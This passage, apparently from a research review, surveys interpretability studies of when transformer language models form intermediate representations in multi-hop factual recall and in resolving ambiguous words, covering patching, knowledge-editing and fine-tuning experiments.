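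A patch can also succeed for reasons other than timing, since it gives the model more computation and may strengthen a signal that was already present. Yao and colleagues found that back-patching worked better for occasional failures, while copying the state from the end of the first hop to the final position usually worked better for consistent failures. They take this to support their distinction between a weak signal and one that the model never passes on. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) likewise interprets back-patching as compensating for weak recall in the lower layers.

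The gains are much smaller when researchers choose the layers in advance. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) always copied states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B. They used 1,024 questions from MuSiQue, a public set of multi-hop questions, and trained a classifier to choose which positions to patch, which turned out to be nearly all of them. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its intermediate steps. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had failed, far below the 42% that Biran and colleagues reported for the same model. The comparison is rough because Jan and colleagues did not exclude questions that depend on individual facts the model didn't know.

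In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) added the missing control, a patch from another question with a different answer. Serval tested SmolLM3 3B on weekday arithmetic, where it answered 96% of one-step questions correctly but only 36% of two-step ones. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. Copying layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control in every test, by 3 to 9 points. Copying layer 19 to layer 10 ranged from 9 points better than the control to 1 point worse. Serval concluded that effects of this size do not reliably show where a model computes the second hop. Recalling facts may work differently from counting days, but nobody has shown that the high repair rates for two-hop recall exceed those of a comparable control.

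Results from models that take audio are also mixed. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) selected layers on 50 samples and measured the effect on a separate 100, which avoids choosing the best layer pair after seeing the answers. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), back-patching changed the outcome on 26 of 300 items in a task where text conflicted with speech, helping on 14 and hurting on 12.

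### Supplying the bridge entity at a chosen layer

A more direct way to test for a deadline is to insert the right bridge entity and vary only the layer. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, did this with questions that describe an entity indirectly, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. Shi took the model's representation of the right country from a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan") and inserted it at the last token of the description.

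Inserting the country in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3 8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion recovered most of the possible gain. The same insertion failed in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found a similar limit in Vicuna 13B, where patches worked best when inserted at layers 6 to 16, although only 46 questions met their criteria.

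These experiments are good evidence that a bridge entity can form too late to be useful, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary failures. In Qwen2.5 7B, Yao and colleagues detected the bridge entity at the end of the first hop by about layer 5 on average, even in consistent failures. That is well within the range where Shi's insertions worked. Patchscopes can make information seem to form earlier than it does, and the two studies used different questions, but the comparison suggests that most of the bridge entities Yao and colleagues detected in this model formed in time.

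### Edited facts that don't reach the second hop

Research on knowledge editing provides a separate test of where the second hop takes place. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it states a new fact, for instance that the capital of Spain is Hartford. One common method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the weight matrix W in a single MLP sublayer so that

(W + ΔW) k = v*

Here k is the vector that the subject, "Spain", produces inside that sublayer, and v* is an output that leads the model to generate "Hartford". The edit takes effect only when a vector similar to k appears in the edited layer.

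Researchers usually edit facts in early layers, because that is where models look up facts about a subject named in the prompt. An edit to Spain's capital should work when that fact is the first hop, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". It should fail when the fact is the second hop, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". This prompt does not name Spain, and if the model looks up Spain's capital only after a representation of Spain has reached the final position, the lookup happens in a layer after the edited one.

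Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested this by editing GPT-J, a 28-layer model, with PMET, another method that edits early MLP sublayers. The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second. Before editing, the model scored 50.6% and 41.7% respectively, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

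Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the unedited model. At the final position, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 made the answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had a negligible effect. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) similarly found that two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large involve MLPs in layers 0 to 10 and a separate cluster around layers 17 to 22.

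They then edited deeper layers as well, using two-hop prompts to work out the change. On one set of multi-hop questions, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 28.4%. Accuracy was 15.1% when they used the same two-hop prompts to edit only early layers, and 17.7% when they used single-hop prompts to edit the deeper layers. The gain depended both on editing deeper layers and on fitting the edit to the vectors that arise there during a two-hop question.

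He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied a ROME edit at different layers of GPT-J. To check how well the model had learned the edited fact, they also asked about that fact alone, in different words from those used for the edit. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Layer of the edit | First hop edited: two-hop question | First hop edited: fact alone | Second hop edited: two-hop question | Second hop edited: fact alone |
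|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 92.5 | 3.9 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 89.6 | 6.7 | 72.1 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 72.5 | 8.9 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 10.0 | 28.1 |

As the edit moves deeper, the new fact becomes less useful as a first hop and more useful as a second hop. Some of the first-hop decline occurs because deep edits are fragile, and they also fail more often on questions about the fact alone. The vector k depends more on the exact wording in higher layers, so a rephrased question often fails to trigger the edit. Fragility can't explain the second-hop rise, because it makes the edits work less often. As a share of accuracy on the fact alone, two-hop accuracy rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20 when the fact is the second hop, and falls from 31% to 10% when it is the first.

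The rise from 3.9% to 10.0% is a change from only about 14 to 36 of the 359 second-hop questions. But Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with other models. In LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, ROME's early edits worked better for the first hop than the second (16.7% vs. 7.8%), while WISE, which edits late layers, worked better for the second (67.4% vs. 49.9%).

He, Chen and colleagues also wrote the same fact into six layers from 5 to 20, which raised second-hop accuracy to 39.8%. That figure probably overstates how well the model was reasoning. When the edited fact is the second hop, the new object is the answer, so a model that names it too readily will score well. After the six edits, the model preserved only 17.0% of facts about similar subjects, compared with 76.3% after a single edit at layer 5. The bias toward naming the new object also makes the 2.9% reported by Zhang and colleagues more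 striking, because the new object was the answer to their questions too.

The editing results support the claim that the second hop draws on deeper layers, but they give less support to the claim that two-hop questions fail because those layers lack the necessary facts. On questions where the edited facts came late in the chain, GPT-J gave the original answer 44.3% of the time before editing and 41.9% of the time after PMET's early edits. The second hop could evidently still use the old fact, presumably from a deeper copy. Two-hop questions might fail when the model has no such copy, as Biran and colleagues suggested, but the editing experiments didn't compare the facts needed for the questions the model got right with those needed for the ones it got wrong.

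Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to the depth of the second hop. Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship, updating the weights in every layer. The models repeated the new facts 97–100% of the time, but when a new fact was the first hop, they answered only about 30% of two-hop questions, compared with 51–54% of the same chains using their original knowledge. The hidden state that should have represented the new country was no closer to that country than before training. When Shi replaced it with the model's normal representation of the new country, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5 7B. Shi concludes that fine-tuning taught the model to output the new answer without changing the representation that the second hop uses. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in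 upper layers, which learned to turn intermediate entities into outputs instead of using them for further reasoning.

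## Ambiguous words read before their context is settled

If a man who is going fishing walks to the bank, the model has to settle on the river sense of "bank" and retrieve that sense from the word's representation when it processes later words. Unlike a two-hop question, this doesn't require the model to look up a second fact after finding the first. Lepori and colleagues studied models that can choose the correct sense but sometimes answer as if they had chosen the wrong one.

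Their opening example is a conversation with Google's Gemini from September 2024. The user wrote that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank, and asked whether there was water there. Gemini said yes, since rivers have banks. The user then asked whether John, who had no cash, could make an ATM transaction at this bank. Gemini said yes again, because most banks have ATMs.

### The race conditions hypothesis

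Lepori and colleagues attribute such errors to the relative timing of two parallel processes, an explanation they call the race conditions hypothesis. Across its layers, the model updates the hidden state at "bank" with the clue about fishing, and it also passes information from that hidden state to the words of the question. If it passes the information on before the clue has settled the meaning of "bank", it is more likely to answer wrongly.

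The hypothesis is that information passes from the ambiguous word to the question only within a limited range of layers, the critical window, and that models fail because the word's meaning is still unsettled in those layers. Evidence for a critical window does not establish this cause of failure, because a model could have such a window and still fail for some other reason.

On this account, the model has the knowledge it needs. Gemma 2, the main model in the study, performed at ceiling when the prompt contained only the clue and the question. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) reports that when the prompt listed the candidate senses, the larger of two Llama 3 models was 98% accurate at judging whether "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. The smaller one was 72% accurate, so a weak grasp of the senses could still cause errors in small models.

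### Cues and distractors

Each test prompt contains a cue, a sentence with an ambiguous word, and a yes/no question, as in "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank ..." A second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so a model that always says yes scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. To make the task harder, Lepori and colleagues inserted up to five random Wikipedia sentences as distractors before or after the cue.

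They built three sets of questions. The first uses 20 ambiguous words, each with a cue for either of two senses. In the second, the cue gives a country's capital a new name, for instance that Egypt's is now Beirut, and the model has to name the capital. The third covers 40 professions, with cues such as "The soldier is somebody's grandmother", and the model has to say whether the person is a man or a woman. The ambiguous words are the cleanest test of timing, because in the other two sets the cue contradicts a stored fact or a stereotype, and a model might read the cue in time but still answer from what it learned in training.

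Accuracy fell sharply in all three sets as the number of distractors grew, even though the longest prompts had only 100 to 200 tokens. Gemma 2 often did better when the cue came before the distractors, and on ambiguous words it did worst when the cue was in the middle. Llama 2 13B showed this U-shaped pattern more consistently.

Attention can cross any number of tokens in a single layer, so information from a cue at the start of the prompt can reach "bank" in as few layers as information from a cue next to it. Timing alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of position. The cause may be what particular attention heads respond to. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière (2025) switched off heads that attend to disambiguating words in small Pythia models, which made the models worse at telling senses apart. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, some of the mechanisms involved were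 highly sensitive to the cue's position and part of speech.

For their interventions inside the network, Lepori and colleagues chose the number of distractors and the cue position that brought accuracy closest to 50%, so that it had room to rise or fall.

| Model | Questions | Distractors | Distractors before the cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Ambiguous words | 3 | 2 | 50.0% |
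| Gemma 2 9B | Renamed capitals | 1 | 1 | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gender | 1 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Ambiguous words | 5 | 0 | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Renamed capitals | 1 | 0 | 34.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Gender | 5 | 3 | 57.9% |

Gemma's accuracy on the gender questions could therefore improve by at most 15 percentage points. Because of the selection, these failure rates also don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

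### Evidence for the critical window

Lepori and colleagues first measured attention from the question's words to the ambiguous word in each of Gemma's 42 layers and found that it was highest in the middle layers. They then applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and compared the scores for "yes" and "no" between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The scores were similar for the two groups until about layer 20, then diverged. Whatever the model's final answer, the lens favoured "no" in the first half of the network and "yes" in much of the second half. Only the size of the preference differed between successes and failures, so the lens did not reveal the answer itself as early as layer 20.

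The attention-blocking experiment provides causal evidence. Blocking attention affected accuracy only in the first half of the network, where blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy and blocking attention to the distractors raised it. The logit lens also began to separate successes from failures at the halfway point. Llama 2 gave very similar results.

But this experiment shows when the model uses the cue, and the hypothesis is about when it uses "bank". The model might still use "bank" to process the question after the cue has stopped mattering. To find out when it stops, researchers need to change the hidden state at "bank" itself, which several groups have done with other questions.

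Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with one for "France". The answer changed to Paris when they did this in the lower layers, but stayed Rome when they did it in the top third of the network. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, ran similar swaps on facts and word forms in four models. Swapping the state at the input word changed the answer in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% in late ones. This drop came at layers 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, but not until layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5 3B. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that the answer becomes fixed at about 70% of the network's depth.

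Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether it matters that upper layers keep refining earlier words. From a chosen layer upwards, they let the current position read only frozen copies of the earlier positions' hidden states. On questions about capitals, three 32-layer models did as well as usual when the freeze began around the middle of the network. When the models had to find an answer in a paragraph, which is closer to using a cue, Llama 2 7B needed unfrozen states up to layer 20, Yi 6B up to layer 25 and Mistral 7B up to layer 30. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar divide in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On ten maths word problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later positions, apart from a few layers at the top.

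The first claim is therefore well supported, although the depth at which the window closes varies by model and task. In most of these experiments, it closes later than the halfway point that Lepori and colleagues found for the cue. If the same holds for "bank" in Gemma 2, the word's meaning has more layers in which to form than they estimated.

### When the meaning forms

Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to see when the ambiguous word acquires its meaning. They inserted the word's hidden state from every second layer into the prompt "Tell me about X X X" and had another language model judge which sense the resulting description expressed. With a cue for the ribbon sense of "bow", Gemma described a bow and arrow from the layer 0 and layer 6 states, and a decorative knot from the layer 8 state. With a cue for water, it described "spring" first as a software framework, then as a season,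 and at layer 8 as a natural source of water.

For each layer, they counted the questions for which the correct sense had appeared at that layer or any earlier one. With distractors in the prompt, this count rose at later layers, as the hypothesis predicts. The count was also lower overall for failures, but this evidence is less clear. In some failures the correct sense never appeared, so the model may have failed to work out the meaning at all, rather than working it out too late. The measure also hides some failures of another kind, since a sense that appears at layer 8 and is gone by layer 12 still counts as present.

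In the examples of "bow" and "spring", the meaning settles well before the middle of the network. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, also found the greatest difference between senses fairly early, in layers 7 to 16 of the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, where the hidden states for two uses of the same word were furthest apart. Agarwal found that the same model stops reading the input word around layers 18 to 20, so without distractors the meaning seems to settle some layers before that point. The comparison is loose, however, because some of Scott and colleagues' sentences, such as "The bank of the river was muddy", put the clue after the ambiguous word, where the model cannot use it to interpret that word. Part of the distance they measured must come from other differences between the sentences.

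Scott and colleagues also found that swapping the word's hidden state in late layers almost completely determined the model's prediction, with about 95% overlap in the ten most likely tokens. This is consistent with the critical window because they measured the prediction for the next token. The model makes that prediction from the position they changed, so no later position had to read the swapped state.

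### Repairing the answer

Lepori and colleagues tried to correct the wrong answers in three ways, each time changing only the hidden state at the ambiguous word:

- In cross-patching, they took the state from the same prompt without distractors and inserted it at the same layer, in the lower half of the network.
- In back-patching, they copied the state from a layer in the upper half to one in the lower half.
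- In frozen back-patching, they did the same but held the copied state fixed until the layer it came from, so that the layers in between could not process it again.

All three raised accuracy on all three sets of questions in both models. For ambiguous words in Gemma, back-patching raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points out of a possible 50.

Copying a state to an earlier layer also gives the model extra computation, which could explain why it helped in the two-hop experiments. Frozen back-patching controls for this. With ambiguous words, it worked about as well as ordinary back-patching for most pairs of layers, so the late state must already have contained the right meaning in a usable form. Extra processing seems to have helped only when the state was copied into layers 2 and 4, where the frozen version did worse.

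The 30-point gain has the same weakness as the repair rates for two-hop questions, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers separately for each question pair. They tried 121 layer pairs in Gemma, and no single one did as well across all the questions as choosing separately. Copying late states into the earliest layers regularly lowered accuracy.

Unlike Biran and colleagues, they controlled for the number of attempts. They added random noise to the word's hidden state more than 200 times per question pair, and accuracy rose only slightly. Accidental success is also less likely here because the model must answer both versions of the question correctly. But the noise was small, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of each value in the state, whereas a patch from a distant layer replaces the state entirely. A stricter control would insert the state of an unrelated word, much as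 Serval did with unrelated prompts for two-hop questions.

### Weak cues and distracting text

Distractors could cause errors without delaying when the meaning settles. Attention weights add up to one, so every added sentence can take some weight away from the cue. "Bank" would then receive a weaker signal about fishing, and its meaning might stay ambiguous in every layer. Back-patching is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because copying a late state would not help if it were as ambiguous as the early one. But if the weak signal builds up over many layers, the meaning would also settle later. Distractors would then cause the delay by weakening the cue, so the two explanations would describe parts of the same process.

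Alternatively, the question's own words might attend to the distractors, in which case the state at "bank" would not be the cause of the errors. Cross-patching tests this by replacing only the state at the ambiguous word and leaving the distractors in the prompt, where the question can still attend to them. In Gemma, accuracy improved with only 11 layers to choose from, so at least part of the damage lies in that state. However, cross-patching inserts a good state at the same layer as the bad one, so it shows that the early state was inadequate but not whether a better one would have formed later.

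Research on retrieval also gives reason to doubt that irrelevant text simply crowds out the cue. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a numeric code in its prompt. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the distractors were codes with a different label, but fell to 0–7% when they repeated the wording of the target sentence with another number. Random Wikipedia sentences look nothing like "I am holding a fishing rod", yet they greatly reduced Gemma's accuracy. One important difference between the tasks is that a question about a code names the label to look for, while a question about a bank doesn't mention fishing rods.

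*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes another form of distraction, in which models assign more probability to any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one. This could explain why a model names a wrong city or colour. It explains wrong answers to yes/no questions less well, because the distractors would have to favour "yes" in some prompts and "no" in others.

### Conversations and newer models

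*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) reports a similar error from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The model advised a man with a fishing pole on footwear for a river bank, then said he would very likely find an ATM there. It sometimes answered correctly, and the paper notes that newer and more powerful models are much less susceptible.

These conversations are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the controlled prompts. In both conversations, the model's first reply mentioned rivers, so the right meaning was already available to the bottom layer as input text. The second question then used "bank" again, next to "ATM", so the model had to interpret the word again, with a strong hint toward the wrong meaning. The error may have arisen at this second "bank", even if the model had understood the first one promptly.

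Mozer and colleagues see the error as a sign of a basic limit of the architecture. Newer models do better, which suggests that training can often work around this limit. A model might settle the meaning of "bank" in earlier layers, or its question tokens might read "fishing" directly and depend less on "bank". Mozer and colleagues did not compare older and newer models layer by layer, so their examples don't show which of these happens.

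## Longer chains, newer models and rival explanations

Late formation is easiest to picture if a model finds the first bridge entity in low layers, uses it to find the next one in higher layers, and reaches the answer last. A delay in the first step then delays every later step. Two-hop questions hardly test this order, because they have only one bridge entity. On longer chains, the answer sometimes seems to appear before the entities it should depend on. Other experiments trace the failures to the training data, and in some of them the order of the layers makes no difference.

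### Answers that appear before their bridge entities

*Layer-Order Inversion* tested the timetable on MQuAKE, a public set of questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). The researchers kept only the questions where a model answered both the full chain and every single hop correctly. They then applied Patchscopes, with Biran and colleagues' settings, to the last token of the subject, where the first bridge entity should form, and to the last token of the question, where the answer should form. They averaged the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could decode each entity.

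On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.61. The researchers call this pattern layer-order inversion. By the routing rule, the last token can't read the bridge entity until the layer after it forms, so if both measurements are right, the early answer can't have come from the bridge entity at the subject.

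The table gives the raw averages and those from a stricter analysis that kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to each question.

| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge at subject | Answer at last token | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |
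| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

Only the last row shows an inversion. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared about four layers after the first bridge entity, much as it did for two-hop questions, although the sample was small, at 42 questions. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity in both models.

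The order at the last token is more consistent. On four-hop questions in GPT-J, the three bridge entities appeared there at layers 13.0, 11.7 and 10.3 on average, and the answer at layer 9.5. The order was also reversed in Llama 3, from layer 19.4 for the first bridge entity to 4.2 for the answer. This conflicts with the idea that the last token receives the entities one after another, but each average includes only the questions for which decoding succeeded.

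Counting individual questions avoids that problem. The researchers did this for Llama 3, using questions where they could decode both the first bridge entity and the answer. The answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. This trend supports their explanation, but 37% is surprisingly high for two-hop questions, whose answers appeared on average more than five layers after the bridge entity. Either Llama 3 often reaches a two-hop answer without using the bridge entity, or Patchscopes gives many false early readings.

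Some of these readings may be false. As the researchers acknowledge, Patchscopes can produce random text from low layers, and this text often names common entities such as countries and cities, which may match the right entity by accident. A single accidental match at layer 2 would lower the average earliest layer, even if the entity otherwise appeared only from layer 15 upwards. With 96 attempts per layer in Llama 3, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match on each independent attempt would give 38% of questions a false match somewhere in the lowest five layers. If longer chains end more often in common answers, false matches would become more frequent with more hops, as the inversions do.

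Filtering weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. For Llama 3 on four-hop questions, the answer's lead over the first bridge entity fell from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with the filter shown in the table, and to 0.2 when the researchers applied a similar filter to the whole dataset. A similarity filter may also keep accidental matches that fit the question's topic. Counting how often equally common wrong answers appear in the same layers would be a better check.

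### Recall and extraction

To explain the inversions, *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that models recall broadly first and select later. In low layers, MLP sublayers retrieve many entities related to the text so far, not necessarily in the order of the hops. Some accumulate at the subject from layer to layer. Others appear at later tokens, where the preceding text can suggest an answer directly. In higher layers, attention at the last token extracts the information that fits the question. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where a British singer's spouse was born, a model might retrieve "London" before it has identified the spouse.

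The researchers express this as a sum over possible routes to the answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One route passes through every bridge entity in turn, and another leads directly from the question to the answer. On this view, the timing seen in two-hop questions reflects only the most probable route.

They also tested whether early information at the last tokens affects the output. They reversed Meng and colleagues' form of activation patching, replacing a single internal value in a normal run with its counterpart from a run with noise added to the subject. The effect of the value at position *i* and layer *ℓ* is the resulting drop in the probability of the right answer:

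effect(i, ℓ) = P_normal(answer) − P_replaced(answer)

In GPT-J, replacing low-layer values at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. The two sets of results don't match well, because Llama 3 had the early answers but depended little on low-layer values at the last tokens, while GPT-J depended on those values but had no inversion in its averages. The test could also miss early guesses that the model made from the relations alone, since those would be much the same in both runs.

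When a model knew each fact separately but failed the full question, Patchscopes detected the entities later in the chain less often in low layers, especially at the last token. In high layers, the answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. The researchers attribute these failures to weak recall and weak extraction, neither of which requires a representation to form late.

Under this account, a bridge entity that forms late does no harm when a direct route supplies the answer, but the model still needs the entity in time when there is no direct route. The account is hard to refute because a suitable mixture of routes could fit almost any order of layers. The researchers also describe their interpretation of the early signal as hypothesis-driven.

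### How much of the success comes from shortcuts

If models often answer through direct associations, researchers who study correctly answered two-hop questions may be timing steps the model didn't need. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove questions that models could answer this way. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions that a model could still answer with the subject removed. They took this second check from Biran and colleagues, who had not searched training text for subjects and answers that occur together.

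The researchers tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. Among questions whose two facts a model knew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly and GPT-4o 7.6% without writing out steps. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it wrote them out. The models' average score was about three times as high on a comparison set with similar relations but no protection against shortcuts.

Overall scores were low, but accuracy differed greatly between types of bridge entity. When the bridge entity was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they answered 6.7% and 5.7% correctly. Years account for 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so they largely determine the overall scores. The high scores for countries come from only 166 questions.

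A fixed schedule of lookups across layers doesn't predict this gap between country and year questions, since both require two lookups. Late formation could still explain it if models identified years in later layers than countries. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and could decode the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which suggests that a clear representation of the year often never forms. They suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

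They also found evidence of real latent reasoning. OLMo 7B's training text is public, so they could confirm that the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Of the 110 questions for which the model learned both facts and was probably not guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point during training. In 12 of these, it learned the individual facts before it could combine them. Models can therefore combine facts without a direct association between subject and answer, but this one did so rarely.

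### Teaching a model two new facts

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

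The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also assigned the right city about the same probability as if the answers had been shuffled, so they were not close to succeeding.

Balesni and colleagues then tested directly whether the models stored the second fact in too early a layer to use it. They argued that if facts were spread evenly across layers, the two facts a chain needs would be in the right order about half the time, so wrong order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. But if a model stored nearly all its facts in the same narrow band of layers, wrong order could make almost every chain fail.

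Their experiment doesn't depend on that assumption. They trained Llama 3 on the first facts by changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts by changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally on combined questions by training all layers. They went through these stages twice. The model still performed at about chance on new combined questions, although its loss fell slightly.

This is the strongest evidence here that storage order isn't a sufficient explanation, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. It isn't conclusive, because training in separate stages made the model worse at recalling the single facts, and the layers whose weights change in training may not be the ones where the model looks a fact up. Another experiment added a training signal that pushed the hidden state at layer 10 towards the bridge entity. The model learned to produce the right state for the training questions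 but not for new ones, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if the bridge entity were reliably present early enough.

Llama 3 did answer some combined questions when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered some when only the first fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions. No document could have contained the answers to these questions, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

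Layer order doesn't obviously explain why models can use a real second fact but not an invented one. Pretraining may have stored copies of the real fact in later layers, as Biran and colleagues' explanation would require. Pretraining may also have taught the model to use the fact from an internal representation of Scala, whereas fine-tuning taught it only to respond to a name in the text.

### Facts learned in the wrong form

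Balesni and colleagues suggest why training on single facts might not be enough for a model to combine them. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as input. A combined question requires the output of the first lookup to serve as the input of the second, and nothing in the training forces the two representations to match.

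*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examined this problem in an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in the two-hop examples. After long training, the model could combine facts in new ways if the second fact had appeared in a two-hop example, even if the first had not. It always failed when the second fact had only appeared alone.

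The bridge entity was clearly present by layer 5, and its representation there was usable. When the researchers swapped in the representation of the same entity from a different fact, the model late in training usually still gave the right answer. The problem was in the layers above. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to convert it into output. A linear function could map the hidden state at layer 5 to the final one almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers must bring in the bridge entity from another position.

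The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the 5% of facts, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states instead of words. They added no two-hop examples, yet the model became substantially better at the combinations it had failed, and the bridge entity did not have to appear any earlier.

In both this training explanation and late formation, the bridge entity appears above the layers that can look up the second fact. They differ on whether the problem is that the bridge entity forms too late or that training hasn't prepared the upper layers to look up the second fact. In this small model, preparing those layers was enough to fix the failure. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also found that the model couldn't use a set of facts as second hops if they had never appeared that way in training, even though it had seen them alone and as first hops.

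Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to remove the mismatch by adding a trivial task in which the model receives a bridge entity and must output it. In their simplest setting, this raised accuracy on unseen combinations to nearly 100% for several types of transformer. Accuracy fell as they gave each subject more relations.

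The same training worked in a model with only one layer, which has no lower and upper layers to put in the wrong order. This model adds up the vectors E of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W:

scores(x₁, …, xₛ) = (E(x₁) + … + E(xₛ)) W

Each input token therefore adds a fixed set of scores for the possible outputs. After the model is trained on the extra task, a bridge entity raises the scores of both itself and its answer. Gradient descent favours solutions that share structure between tasks, so a subject that raises the score of a bridge entity also comes to raise the score of that entity's answer. The relation words then select the right kind of output. The model now links the subject directly to the answer, although the two never appeared together in training.

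Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut and found signs of similar links in fine-tuned large models that answered two-hop questions correctly. Such shortcuts are hard to rule out, because a link can form this way even if the subject and answer never share a document. Correct answers may therefore be weak evidence of when a bridge entity must form.

Exposure to combined facts also seems to help only with the people those facts are about. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Without combined facts in pretraining, models answered about 97% of single-hop questions but almost no two-hop ones. The researchers then added combined facts for some of the people, such as the birthday of a person's friend, without naming the friend. The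 best of nine data mixtures raised two-hop accuracy for these people to 76%, on questions that had not appeared in fine-tuning. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under all nine.

Stating the friend's name in every combined fact did not help, but mixing those facts with versions that left the name out did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people instead of a general method for combining facts. They didn't measure when the bridge entities formed, so a model could still have failed on the other people partly because of timing. But any such delay would have to depend on which people appeared in combined facts, and training would have caused it.

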